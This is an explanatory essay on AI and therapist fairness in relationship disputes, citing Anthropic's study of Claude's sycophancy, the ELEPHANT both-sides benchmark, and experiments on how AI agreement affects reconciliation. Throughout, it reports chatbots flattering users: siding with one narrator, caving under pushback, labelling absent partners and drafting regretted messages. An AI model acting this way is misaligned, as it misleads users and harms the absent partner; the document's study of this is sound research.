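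*Keeping or Ending Commitments*, a book excerpt on psychotherapy and clients' ethical lives, describes a woman whose husband had Parkinson's disease, was coping badly and was verbally abusive. At the end of her first session, her therapist told her that he would never change and that she could live with the abuse or get out. She was offended that the therapist had treated her commitment to her husband so lightly. The therapist may have been right to take the abuse seriously, but one session with the wife was not enough to conclude that her husband would never change.

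Under standard 5.14 of the California association's code (CAMFT), therapists don't give professional opinions about a person's psychological condition unless they have treated or assessed that person, or unless they disclose how limited their information is and add suitable cautions. Farid's therapist could therefore say that Helen sounds anxious about conflict, as long as she adds that she has never met Helen, but she couldn't flatly tell him that Helen has a personality disorder. The rule is fairly lenient, and Farid may repeat the opinion at home without the caveat.

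### How often Claude sides with the user

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes in detail how a chatbot handles such conversations. Anthropic sampled a million claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. An automatic classifier then picked out the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, rather than for facts or general opinions. Of these, 12% were mainly about relationships.

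Another classifier measured sycophancy by judging whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of guidance conversations overall and 25% of those about relationships. Only spirituality had a higher rate, at 38%. In one common pattern, Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. In another, it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

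About 4,500 of the 37,657 guidance conversations (12%) were about relationships, and a quarter of those, about 1,130, were sycophantic. That is only one in 565 of the 639,000 conversations. But 9% of all guidance conversations were sycophantic, or about 3,390, so relationships made up an eighth of the guidance conversations and a third of the sycophantic ones.

Anthropic partly attributes this to pushback. Users challenged Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Anthropic's explanation is that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure when it has heard only one side. This is plausible, but it can't explain most of the sycophancy. If those two rates applied to relationship conversations, we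 would expect sycophancy in about 11% of them (0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9%). The actual figure was 25%. Either pushback has a much stronger effect when the subject is a partner, or Claude often sides with the user before any pushback.

The researchers then tried to train Claude out of the habit. They identified typical forms of pushback, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and created artificial relationship scenarios that used them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a separate instance graded how well each followed Anthropic's constitution.

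The researchers tested the resulting models on real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. They gave the new model part of each conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already said. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and it improved in other domains too.

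The test used conversations that had already gone wrong, so it doesn't show that the everyday rate fell from 25% to 12.5%. Anthropic also can't say how much the new training data contributed, because many other things changed between the models. Claude did the grading, although people checked a small subset by hand, and Claude's users aren't a representative sample of any other group.

### The same quarrel from both sides

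A chatbot that agrees with Farid might be right about Helen, or it might be siding with whoever tells the story. One way to find out is to have Helen tell the story too. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests models this way using posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o took 1,591 posts whose narrators had been cleared by readers and rewrote each from the other person's point of view. The model being tested then had to judge the narrator of each version as either at fault or not at fault.

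The score is the share of disputes in which a model tells both the original narrator and the opposing one that they weren't in the wrong. Across 11 models, it averaged 48%.

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test on newer models with 1,000 pairs. They ran it in the ordinary chat apps in May 2026 and through the API, the programming interface that developers and most researchers use. The table shows the share of disputes in which each model cleared both sides.

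| Model | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0% | 82.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9% | 11.1% |

Three of the four models did considerably worse in the app, which is what Farid would be using, while DeepSeek did much better there. Klem and Peters suspect that the apps' built-in instructions to be warm and supportive are partly responsible for the worse results, but their design can't establish this. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default by the time they ran the test in the app. They ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, which may matter because Wang's course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), found less of this behaviour in the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

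A model that told every narrator they were in the wrong would score 0%, the same as a perfectly consistent judge. So a low score rules out one kind of unfairness but not that of blaming every narrator, including the half whom Reddit's readers had cleared.

A model can also fail this test without flattering anyone. Two people who describe a quarrel usually choose different facts, and an honest judge who hears them separately may reasonably clear each of them. GPT-4o may have shifted the facts in a similar way when it rewrote the stories. If so, some of the 48% reflects one-sided evidence and would remain even if developers removed all flattery from their models. The sensible answer to many of these posts is that one account isn't enough for a verdict, but the test allows only two fixed answers, and neither says this.

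### How an account becomes a verdict

One partner's account usually begins with a selection of facts. Farid types that his wife, Helen, secretly gave her brother $4,000 of their savings and that he found out three months later from a bank statement. He can vouch for all of this except "secretly". He leaves out that Helen remembers telling him while he was cooking, perhaps because he doesn't believe her.

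Farid's account is poor evidence on the point he cares about most, whether Helen hid the loan. Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that she hid it and that she mentioned it but he forgot. In either case, Farid would say she never told him, so his saying it should leave the reader at 50%, however sincere he is.

Then he asks whether he is wrong to feel betrayed. Wording this as a neutral question may not get him a neutral answer, because what a prompt takes for granted seems to matter more than how it is phrased. Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Sweet Talkers*, wrote 300 descriptions of romantic problems and turned each into eight versions, some phrased as questions and others as statements or commands. Half of the resulting 2,400 prompts presupposed that the user was right. In the replies of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, grammatical form alone made no systematic difference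 to sycophancy, while the presupposition had a stronger influence.

Models also tend to agree with the partner who is talking. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a man had pretended to his girlfriend of two years that he was unemployed and broke, and asked whether he was in the wrong. GPT-4o cleared him, calling his behaviour "unconventional" and saying that it seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship beyond money. His girlfriend might have said that she had spent two years with a liar. The researchers also collected 3,777 statements with doubtful assumptions built in, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me", and models failed to challenge the assumption in 86% of cases.

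If the chatbot does hold back, the user can press it. Farid might reply that it isn't listening and add three more occasions on which Helen was vague about money. This feels to him like context, and some of it may be, but it is still only his account. Anthropic describes a user who asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched its answer back and forth when the user objected. Opus 4.7 answered that the texts themselves weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

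Even a mild follow-up may make a model side more with the user. When Choi and colleagues asked the models "Are you sure?", the second replies accepted the user's premises and moral position more often than the first, though the increase for moral position was smaller in Gemini. The finding about premises is shaky because the automatic scores often disagreed with human ratings.

By this stage the chatbot may have given Helen a label. In a separate study, Anthropic examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might be distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. Its examples include Claude calling behaviour "toxic" or "manipulative" and telling users what to prioritise in their relationships. Severe cases were rare, at roughly one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements. Relationships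 and lifestyle had the highest overall rate of any topic, about 9.5%. Users in these conversations mostly asked for the verdicts and accepted them with little resistance, so a chatbot can settle on a firm label even when the user doesn't push back.

Anthropic found a group of about 50 conversations in which people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. Many regretted it immediately, and some said the message hadn't sounded like them. Users gave conversations with this kind of risk more thumbs-up ratings than average, but ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgements or scripts. A developer who trains on ratings given at the moment of advice will miss much of this regret. The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and it relied on automatic classification of fairly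 subjective qualities.

### Effects on willingness to make up

In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI's agreement influences the person it agrees with (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026).

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit's readers had judged them to be at fault. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. They then wrote a message to the other person and rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to make amends. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot. The researchers had set up one version to endorse the user's actions, at about the rate of leading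 commercial models, and another to disapprove. The differences between endorsement and criticism were:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own quarrels, presumably because they arrived with firmer views, but half a point on a seven-point scale is still a lot for one short conversation. In their messages to the other person, 75% of those in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the endorsing condition.

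Whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these judgements, and neither did telling people it came from an AI. Participants trusted the adviser more when they thought it was human, but endorsement swayed them about equally either way. Endorsement had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, and many participants described the endorsing chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Participants also rated its replies as better and were about 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

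Cheng and colleagues acknowledge an important limitation of their experiments, which compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition. The endorsing chatbot may have made people less willing to apologise, or the critical one may have made them more willing, and the data don't show which. The researchers had found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as agreement, which suggests that a chatbot can't avoid taking Farid's side just by sounding noncommittal.

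More willingness to repair may also not always be better. Outside readers had at least judged the participant to be at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had heard the other side in the live chats, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments measured intentions straight afterwards, so they don't show what happened later.

### When the lone user needs support

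Farid could be right about Helen. She may have hidden the loan, and there may be others. He may also need somebody to be kind to him at one in the morning before he can think about her side. A chatbot that answered every complaint with "but how does your wife feel?" would be maddening, and it could be dangerous for a user who describes abuse.

An AI can be kind to the partner who is talking while staying cautious about the one who is absent. If it tells Farid "That sounds painful," he knows best whether that is true, but "She betrayed you" is a claim about Helen. *Strategic use of observer-perspective questions in couples therapy* analyses a session with Colin, who had recently learned that his partner, Anna, had had an affair years earlier. The therapist first put Colin's hurt into words, which he confirmed, and could do this without deciding what sort of person Anna was.

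Researchers' measures don't always distinguish the two. ELEPHANT also scores single replies for validation, which includes acknowledging the user's feelings. *FIGS* (2026), a rival benchmark, argues that this counts warmth as sycophancy. In its tests, replies made as cold as possible passed ELEPHANT, but most failed its own measure of whether the user got the right amount of validation. Klem and Peters found a related problem when they checked the automatic scoring by hand. Two human raters judged that 31% and 36% of a sample of replies accepted the user's framing uncritically, while the automatic judge's figure was 53%. The both-sides test avoids this problem because it only counts verdicts.

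When one partner won't come to therapy, "talk to someone together" is useless advice. William Doherty, a professor at the University of Minnesota, developed a protocol for such cases, which The Family Institute calls couple-sensitive individual therapy. The therapist treats one person while considering the relationship too. The institute still considers joint therapy more effective for relationship distress, but Farid doesn't have that option if Helen has refused it.

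A chatbot can probably do some of this work. In the trial by Vowels and colleagues, a single chatbot session helped about as much as the writing exercise. This is encouraging because the exercise is meant to make people less sure of their own account of a quarrel, and the sycophantic conversations had the opposite effect. The similar improvement could also mean that people feel better about a quarrel after a while whatever they do. But the trial is evidence against the view that talking to an AI without one's partner is bound to harm a relationship.

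### What the therapists' habits would require of an AI

The easiest habit for a chatbot to copy from couples therapists is asking about the absent partner's side before giving an opinion. Asking Farid "What would Helen say happened in March?" might lead him to mention the conversation in the kitchen, which would change the problem from a secret to a disagreement about memory. Couples therapists ask such questions with both partners present. *Strategic use of observer-perspective questions* describes therapists asking one spouse what the other may be thinking or feeling, or what the other does that helps the relationship. A chatbot would have to rely on Farid's guess about Helen, which may be unfair to her, but making even a bad guess would remind him that she has her own account of what happened.

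The evidence for this habit is indirect. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and people who read such replies were less willing to make amends. That fits the idea that hearing about the other person helps. But the critical replies also told people they were wrong, and that criticism alone might explain the difference. A better test would compare a chatbot that asks about the partner without criticizing the user with one that does neither, and ask both partners how things were a month later.

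A chatbot that declined to diagnose would be applying standard 5.14 more strictly than therapists do. A therapist who offers a cautious opinion about Helen can revise it if she comes in, and Farid can see the therapist hesitate. A chatbot can attach the same caution to every reply, but users will soon skip it. It would be safer for the chatbot to discuss what Helen did and not what disorder she might have. Current models can do this at least some of the time. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples of good replies, a user wrote that he felt he had a "psycho girlfriend", and GPT-5 sympathised, suggested looking at specific behaviour instead of labels, and asked what had been happening.

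A chatbot also has to hold its position when the user is merely annoyed, and change it when the user brings new facts. Anthropic's stress test suggests that developers can train models to do this better, although it graded the replies and didn't measure what happened to the relationships. Quick fixes look less promising. Cheng and colleagues got mixed results from rewriting the user's prompt in the third person, steering models through further training, and using models tuned for truthfulness. They also found that the preference data developers use in training favors sycophantic replies, so developers who want a chatbot to behave this way have to counteract part of their own training data.

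Drafting messages needs particular care because many of the users who sent Claude's words regretted it. If Farid asks for a text to Helen, the chatbot could first ask what he wants to happen after she reads it, then keep the draft close to his own words.

Farid can also run a rough version of the both-sides test himself. He opens a new chat, with memory switched off, and describes the loan as Helen would, in the first person and as fairly as he can. If the chatbot supports her too, its support for him the night before was very little evidence of who was right.

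## Staying fair to both partners in the therapy room

Once Helen agrees to come, the therapist no longer has to guess at her side. But Helen now hears everything the therapist says to Farid, and a kind word to him can sound like a judgment against her. Suppose that ten minutes into the first session Farid says, "She took four thousand dollars and hid it from me." Helen answers, "I told you in the kitchen. You weren't listening, as usual," and they both look at the therapist.

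### Four ways to answer them

Therapists are usually advised to stay neutral, but they have meant quite different things by this. A group of family therapists in Milan made neutrality one of three guidelines for running a session (Selvini Palazzoli, Boscolo and colleagues, *Hypothesizing–circularity–neutrality*, 1980). They wanted to avoid forming a coalition with any one member of the family. If somebody asked the family afterwards whose side the therapist had taken, they should be "puzzled and uncertain" (quoted in Woolley, *Neutrality of Therapist in Couple and Family Therapy*, 2019). *Systemic Family Therapy* (2022), a set of training slides from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, adds that neutrality depends on the therapist's behaviour over the whole session rather than her private disposition. With a couple called Helen and Farid, for example, she might ask Helen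 what Farid does when he thinks Helen has hidden something, and a minute later ask Farid what Helen does when she thinks he isn't listening. She gives each of them her full attention in turn and doesn't rule on what happened between them.

Gianfranco Cecchin, one of the Milan therapists, later recast neutrality as curiosity. His paper *Hypothesising, circularity and neutrality revisited* (1987) invites the therapist to stay interested in every account instead of deciding which one is true. In practice this can look a bit like the television detective Columbo, according to *Colombo-style Curiosity* (2013), a page from the British mental health charity Anna Freud. The therapist investigates slowly and rather naively, and shares her hunches. She might say, "I'm puzzled. You both remember that evening, but only one of you remembers talking about money. What else was going on?"

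Ivan Boszormenyi-Nagy, the psychiatrist who founded contextual therapy, wanted therapists to openly take each person's side in turn and to ask each person to consider what they owe the others. He called this multidirected partiality. A therapist might tell Farid that finding the transfer on a bank statement must have been a shock, then tell Helen that it must hurt to be called a liar about something she remembers saying. The approach also includes people outside the room whom the therapy may affect, such as Helen's brother.

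The last version of fairness is equal speaking time. The therapist says, "Farid, you've had five minutes, so Helen, take the next five." This is the easiest version to measure and probably the least informative. If Helen spends her five minutes answering Farid's accusation, they have spoken for equal time but haven't discussed her concerns.

The differences matter more if Helen later admits that she never mentioned the loan. A therapist who only avoids coalitions may be reluctant to comment on it. A curious therapist will ask what made it hard to tell Farid. That is a good question, but Farid could wait a long time for somebody to acknowledge that Helen lied to him. Multidirected partiality lets the therapist say plainly that she lied and then take the time to understand why. That makes it the most attractive of the four when somebody has done something wrong, although each partner has to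 sit through the therapist's sympathy for the other.

### Keeping a balance during the session

Karl Tomm, a psychiatrist at the University of Calgary, thinks strict neutrality is impossible because any action affirms something, and doing nothing is also an action when people expect the therapist to act. In *Interventive Interviewing*, he compares the therapist to a tightrope walker who stays up by constantly moving. On this view, a therapist can lean towards one partner for a few minutes as long as she then returns to a balanced position.

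A videotape of his own work taught Tomm how much a therapist's question can affect a couple. The couple had gone several weeks without an argument and were happily discussing the change when he asked, "What problems would you like to talk about today?" They drifted into a bitter argument about which of them needed therapy more. Tomm didn't realize his question had contributed to the argument until a colleague pointed it out.

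Therapists usually begin by joining, or starting an alliance with each partner. In a 2019 primer in Psychotherapy Bulletin, Heatherington, Friedlander and Escudero recommend pointing out feelings that people share. They recommend this partly because even experienced therapists tend to work on their own bond with each person and neglect the clients' sense of common purpose. With Helen and Farid, for instance, a therapist could point out that each feels the other won't take their word for anything.

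The therapist can also describe a pattern instead of looking for a culprit. For example, the therapist might point out that when Farid checks the bank statements, Helen tells him less, which leads him to check more. In *Couple Therapy in the 21st Century*, Lebow and Snyder (2023) find this approach in most forms of couples therapy, under different names.

Circular questions help uncover such patterns. The therapist asks another family member how they see a father's relationship with his child, then asks the father the same thing, rather than asking him whether he is too close to the child. A couple has no third member to ask, so the therapist might ask each partner, "When money comes up, who goes quiet first?" If Helen and Farid give different answers, the therapist learns that they see the pattern differently, without having to decide who is right.

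Sometimes a therapist has to treat the partners differently to keep the session fair. In *Bad Couples Therapy* (Psychotherapy Networker, 2002), William Doherty describes a client who kept interrupting his wife. Doherty reminded the couple that neither should interrupt the other, and the husband agreed but soon interrupted again. Finally Doherty told him, "David, stop interrupting your wife." After that, whenever David interrupted, Doherty kept looking at the wife and waved David's comments away. David got all the reprimands, but his wife was able to finish her sentences.

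He also describes a failure by a more experienced therapist. A newly married woman had three school-age children from before the marriage, and her husband felt left out because the couple had so little time alone. The therapist supported the wife's decision to put the children first and said that, as a wife and mother herself, she knew these demands. The wife burst into tears at being so well understood. When the therapist gently asked the husband for his thoughts, he said he had been selfish and promised to ask for less. Everybody seemed pleased, but a few days later the husband rang to end the therapy.

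In such moments, the primer advises therapists to approach the unhappy partner, explore his reluctance without getting defensive, and ask whether he is willing to try a task instead of assigning it. This husband had hidden his reluctance, so the therapist would have needed to be suspicious of how quickly he gave in. She could have said, "I've been talking as if your wife's evenings were the only thing at stake. What have I missed?"

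### What the alliance research found

This husband and wife probably had very different alliances with their therapist by the end of the session. When one partner's alliance is much stronger than the other's, researchers call it a split alliance.

The alliance seems to matter in couples and family work. Friedlander and her colleagues combined 40 samples in a 2018 meta-analysis and found a correlation of 0.297 between the strength of the alliance and the outcome of treatment. If 100 couples had strong alliances, 100 had weak ones, and half of all the couples improved, a correlation of about 0.3 would mean that roughly 65 of those with strong alliances improved, compared with 35 of the others. Fluckiger (2018) covered 295 studies of face-to-face and online individual therapy and found a similar correlation, 0.278, for face-to-face therapy.

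These are correlations, so some of the effect may run the other way, since people tend to like a therapist when their marriage is improving. The studies also mix couples with families. *Alliance in Couple and Family Therapy*, an earlier meta-analysis by Friedlander, Escudero and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.26 across 24 studies, only seven of which were about couples.

An average can also hide exactly the problem that couples therapists worry about. Suppose Helen and Farid each rate their alliance with the therapist from 1 to 10:

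| Situation | Helen | Farid | Mean | Gap | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fairly satisfied | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Split alliance | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Helen won over, Farid slipping | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Neither satisfied | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The first two rows have the same mean, though in the second Farid may be about to quit. The third row is more worrying if the goal is to raise the mean, because the therapist has raised it to 7, from scores of 6 and 6, by delighting Helen at Farid's expense. The gap between the partners' scores isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero when both dislike the therapist equally. Looking at the gap and the lower score together makes more sense.

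Friedlander's 2018 meta-analysis found that more split alliances were associated with worse outcomes. Welmers van de Poll (2020), in *Alliance discrepancies in home based family treatment*, interprets it as showing that such discrepancies predict a poor outcome more strongly than weak individual alliances do. The clients' alliance with each other, or their shared sense of purpose in therapy, also predicted outcomes better than their individual bonds with the therapist. The evidence on splits isn't settled. Another meta-analysis, of treatment involving families, found no significant link between split alliances and outcomes, but few of its studies had measured splits.

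*Examining the Role of Therapeutic Alliance and Split Alliance on Couples’ Relationship* (Hughes, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) studied 298 heterosexual couples who had two sessions with a facilitator. Couples who disagreed about the strength of their alliance with the facilitator did worse a month later. The researchers suggest that a partner who thinks the facilitator is on the other side expects rejection, and withdraws or retaliates in self-protection. They also cite earlier studies in which the alliance predicted outcomes only when the partners agreed about it, and couples who differed more about it by the fourth session were more likely to drop out.

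This is weaker evidence than the number of couples suggests. Nobody had validated the alliance questionnaires, and there were only ten facilitators. The men's average rating was 52 and the women's was 55, and the highest rating anyone gave was 60. Many of the "splits" were therefore probably between one satisfied partner and one very satisfied partner, a much smaller difference than between ratings of 9 and 3.

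A larger study suggests that a split needn't do lasting harm. *Split Alliance and Relationship Satisfaction in Couples Therapy* (Yetter, 2026), a master's thesis at Brigham Young University, used records from 1,149 couples who rated the alliance at every session. Couples whose split closed by the end of treatment were about as satisfied with their relationship as those who never had one, while couples who finished with a split were less satisfied. Yetter concludes that the effect depends largely on how the therapist responds, but the comparison doesn't establish this, because some splits may have closed on their own as the relationship improved. The results are still a good reason to measure the alliance repeatedly, since a single rating can't distinguish a bad week from a lasting split.

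### The case against neutrality

Feminist critics argued that treating two people evenly can protect whichever of them has more power. Suppose Farid expects Helen to clear any purchase over $50 with him, while he buys whatever he likes. "The more he checks, the less she tells him" still describes their pattern accurately, but it leaves out that he made the rule and she has to follow it. A therapist could give them equal time and equal sympathy for a year without addressing the rule. Doherty credits feminists with being among the first to see that couples therapists can't avoid moral positions, and agrees that a therapist who claims to be neutral will act on whatever traditional ideas she has about men and women.

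Neutrality can get uncomfortable, as in Tomm's own example of interviewing a man who had sexually abused his stepdaughter and wouldn't take responsibility for it. Tomm became so frustrated that he went out into the hallway, where he worked out hypotheses about how the actions of the man's wife and stepdaughter, along with the man's childhood memories, fitted into a pattern that included the abuse. This calmed him, and when he returned the man opened up and turned out to be furious with himself. Tomm regards this as a success for neutrality, and perhaps it did help the man to change. But in the hypotheses that calmed Tomm, a child's behaviour was part of the explanation for her abuse, which is what the critics feared. Therapists have the clearest reason to suspend neutrality when a case involves violence or coercion.

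Doherty himself objects to individualism in therapy. He has heard experienced therapists say proudly, "I'm not here to save marriages; I'm here to help people." He thinks they are taking a moral position without noticing it, one that favours a client's present happiness over their commitments. He describes Monica, whose husband of 18 years had an affair, had a breakdown and asked for a divorce, all within about a month. After two sessions, her therapist suggested that she pursue the divorce. When she resisted, he attributed her resistance to unfinished grief for her mother, who had died when Monica was small. She fired him, and the couple later recovered with the help of a different therapist.

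Doherty's later essay *Clients Deal with Ethics Too* extends the argument to people outside the room. A divorced father he calls Bruce was about to move away and abandon his children, as he had done after his first divorce. Doherty didn't want to lecture him, but asking only what Bruce needed would have implied that nobody else counted. So he listened to Bruce's pain, affirmed him as a father, told him what his leaving would probably do to the children, and challenged him when he played this down. Bruce stayed. Doherty thinks a therapist who hears such a dilemma is an ethical consultant whether she likes it or not.

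It is harder to say how often therapists' values distort their work. The APA task force mentioned earlier found that family therapists leaned towards husbands and towards marriage, but that was in 1975. The therapists in Doherty's cases mostly lean the other way, but he chose those cases to make a point. They show that skilled therapists can be biased without knowing it, but not how often this happens.

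The best reply to the critics is that much of the dispute is about the word "neutrality". Woolley distinguishes between not siding with or against a person and having no values or stance on behaviour. Family therapists, including Doherty, have consistently rejected the second as impossible and destructive, but that objection doesn't apply to the first. The therapist can tell Farid that the $50 rule is unfair and still care as much about him as about Helen.

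Tomm would add that a therapist with strong convictions still needs some neutrality to see the other side of an issue. He warns that therapists who are too sure of the correct solution can force it on their clients. Doherty's alternative carries this risk too. He compares divorce to an amputation, and cites research by the sociologist Linda Waite in which most unhappy spouses who stayed in nonviolent marriages for five years reported marked improvement. But these spouses chose to stay, and those whose marriages kept getting worse were presumably more likely to leave. Farid is close to leaving, so a therapist who supports the marriage is also taking Helen's side.

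Doherty wants therapists to make their values known, which would at least let Farid object. But a couple in crisis may not feel able to look for a therapist whose values suit them both. It seems reasonable for a therapist to be open and fairly firm about conduct, such as honesty over money, and much more hesitant about whether the two should stay together, since they, rather than the therapist, will have to live with that decision.

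### The mediators' rule

Mediators, who help people negotiate an agreement, have a stricter version of the rule. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (AAA/ABA/ACR, 2005), issued by three American professional bodies, defines impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice". A mediator must also avoid appearing partial, and must withdraw if she can't be impartial. The Pennsylvania Bar Association was still encouraging mediators to follow these general standards in May 2025.

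The Association of Family and Conciliation Courts (AFCC) and the American Bar Association led a revision of the 2000 standards for family mediators, published as AFCC's *Model Standards for Family and Divorce Mediation* (2025). The standards define impartiality as freedom from bias "in word, action, or appearance" and a commitment to help all the participants rather than any one of them. A mediator whose impartiality is compromised must withdraw, even if both parties want her to stay. She must never pressure them into settling, and she must not provide therapy.

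Suppose Helen and Farid separate and have to divide their remaining savings. If both understand their options and freely choose to give Farid 60%, a mediator should not prefer 50%. A couples therapist, however, might wonder aloud why Helen gave in so quickly. The therapist may also hope for particular changes, such as fewer secrets or less shouting, and couples usually come to therapy because they want such changes too.

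Mediators, too, have to make judgements about power and fairness. Under the 2025 standards, they must address anything that undermines a party's ability to take part, including financial pressure, and they may end a mediation if the parties are about to sign something unconscionable or unsafe. They make these judgements to protect the parties' free choice, while a therapist may also be trying to change what the partners want.

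### What an outsider can check

Woolley gives two main definitions of neutrality. In one, the clients believe the therapist isn't aligned against any of them. In the other, the therapist isn't inwardly aligned with or against anyone. Nobody can observe that inner state directly, and the therapist may misjudge her own, so an outsider has to rely on what the clients report and what the therapist does.

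Helen and Farid could each rate the session without seeing the other's answers. In *Alliance predicting progress in couple therapy* (2021), each partner also answered questions about the other's alliance with the therapist. Such questions could reveal that Farid feels outnumbered even when he likes the therapist. But the husband who called himself selfish might have given the therapist full marks that afternoon, and somebody who has just heard a deserved criticism may feel unheard for a week. Low scores are a reason to look at the session more closely, but they don't prove that the therapist was unfair.

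An observer can also check whether the therapist responds to the same conduct in the same way, by swapping the partners' names in a transcript and asking whether her replies still seem right. If she calls it controlling when Farid reads Helen's messages, she should say the same when Helen reads his. But it can be hard to decide which cases are the same. Doherty once pressed a couple, two years into their marriage, to share authority equally over the wife's 14-year-old son. He later decided that this was unfair to her, because her new husband hadn't raised the boy and the boy didn't see him as a father. Unequal treatment can be fair, but the therapist should have a reason for it that would still apply if the partners changed places.

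Steering is harder to spot because it can consist of reasonable questions. An observer could note which options the therapist raises, how long she spends on each, and what she does after a partner says no. Misleading statements can also steer. In October 2025 the American Bar Association issued an opinion on such statements by lawyers who mediate, and the American Arbitration Association's *Avoiding Misleading Mediator Communications* explains that the opinion holds them to a higher standard of candour than advocates. A mediator who exaggerates Farid's chances of losing in court to get him to settle is steering him, even if the settlement is a good one. The signs may be milder with a therapist. If Farid has said three times that he wants to talk about separating, and each time she suggests a weekend away with Helen, anyone reading the transcript can see which outcome she favours.

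## AI as a mediator between two people

Suppose Helen and Farid can't afford more therapy sessions and use an AI to mediate instead. The AI could do this in at least four ways. It can check messages before they are sent. If Farid types "You're a liar and always have been", the AI suggests a better wording, and Helen doesn't see the original or the suggestion. It can join their chat and comment where both can read it. It can interview each of them alone before they talk. Or it can take the facts from both and propose terms, such as how to split the savings.

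The model gets a very different view of the quarrel in each case:

| Form | What the model sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a message | One partner's draft, and perhaps the recent chat | How the other partner will take it |
| Commenting in a live exchange | Everything both partners write in the chat | Whatever they said in the kitchen |
| Interviewing each side | One partner's account at a time | The other account, unless somebody passes it on |
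| Proposing terms | Facts and figures that the partners enter | Usually the quarrel itself |

### Rewriting a message before it goes out

*SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat app for couples based on Nonviolent Communication, a method in which people say what they observed, what they feel, what they need and what they would like, without blame. When a user presses send, the app holds the message while a language model checks it for personal judgements, labels, commands and accusations. If the model finds any, a pop-up suggests a rewording. The user can edit the message or send the original, and the app never sends a rewrite on its own. Users can also press a button to have the model read the last 20 messages and explain what each partner may be feeling and needing. Only the user who asked sees the explanation.

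The researchers compared three versions of the app with an ordinary chat. One version only warned the user about verbal aggression. A neutral version added the rewordings and explanations in a flat, robotic tone. An empathetic version offered the same help warmly. It also rewarded successful revisions with thumbs-up emojis and points, because people in earlier interviews had complained that nobody noticed their efforts to stay calm.

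Eighteen couples took part, mostly in their twenties, and the analysis covers 31 people. Each couple argued by text in four sessions of up to 16 minutes, one with each version and one with no help. They argued about real disagreements of their own or common ones from a list, but the researchers left out the most heated topics. After each session, the participants rated it on scales from 1 to 7. The medians were:

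| What people rated | No help | Warning only | Neutral | Empathetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their communication | 5.00 | 5.29 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| Reflection and empathy | 5.17 | 5.50 | 5.83 | 6.00 |
| Effect on the relationship | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.67 | 5.67 |

Both versions that suggested rewordings did reliably better than no help on communication and on the relationship, but only the empathetic version also did reliably better on reflection and empathy. The warning alone wasn't reliably better than no help on any measure. So it seems that angry people need a suggestion about what to write as well as a reason to stop.

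These ratings are self-reported, and participants could see which version they were using. One participant also admitted to deliberately typing harsh messages to see what the app would suggest, which is a sensible way to learn from it but isn't much like a real fight.

The couples could then use the app for real conflicts over four weeks, and seven couples completed this phase. They could take any quarrel elsewhere if it felt too private, so the worst quarrels are probably missing from the data. Seven couples were too few for useful statistics, but the interviews suggested that the neutral version suited real fights better. Several people said they had no patience for long, warm messages when they were furious. A few doubted that anybody would switch to a separate app in the middle of an argument.

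Chan and colleagues kept the AI's help private because they feared that partners would treat a visible AI as a referee and compete for its approval. Private advice also lets Farid soften his words without seeming to give in to Helen. Both points are plausible, but the study did not include a visible mediator for comparison.

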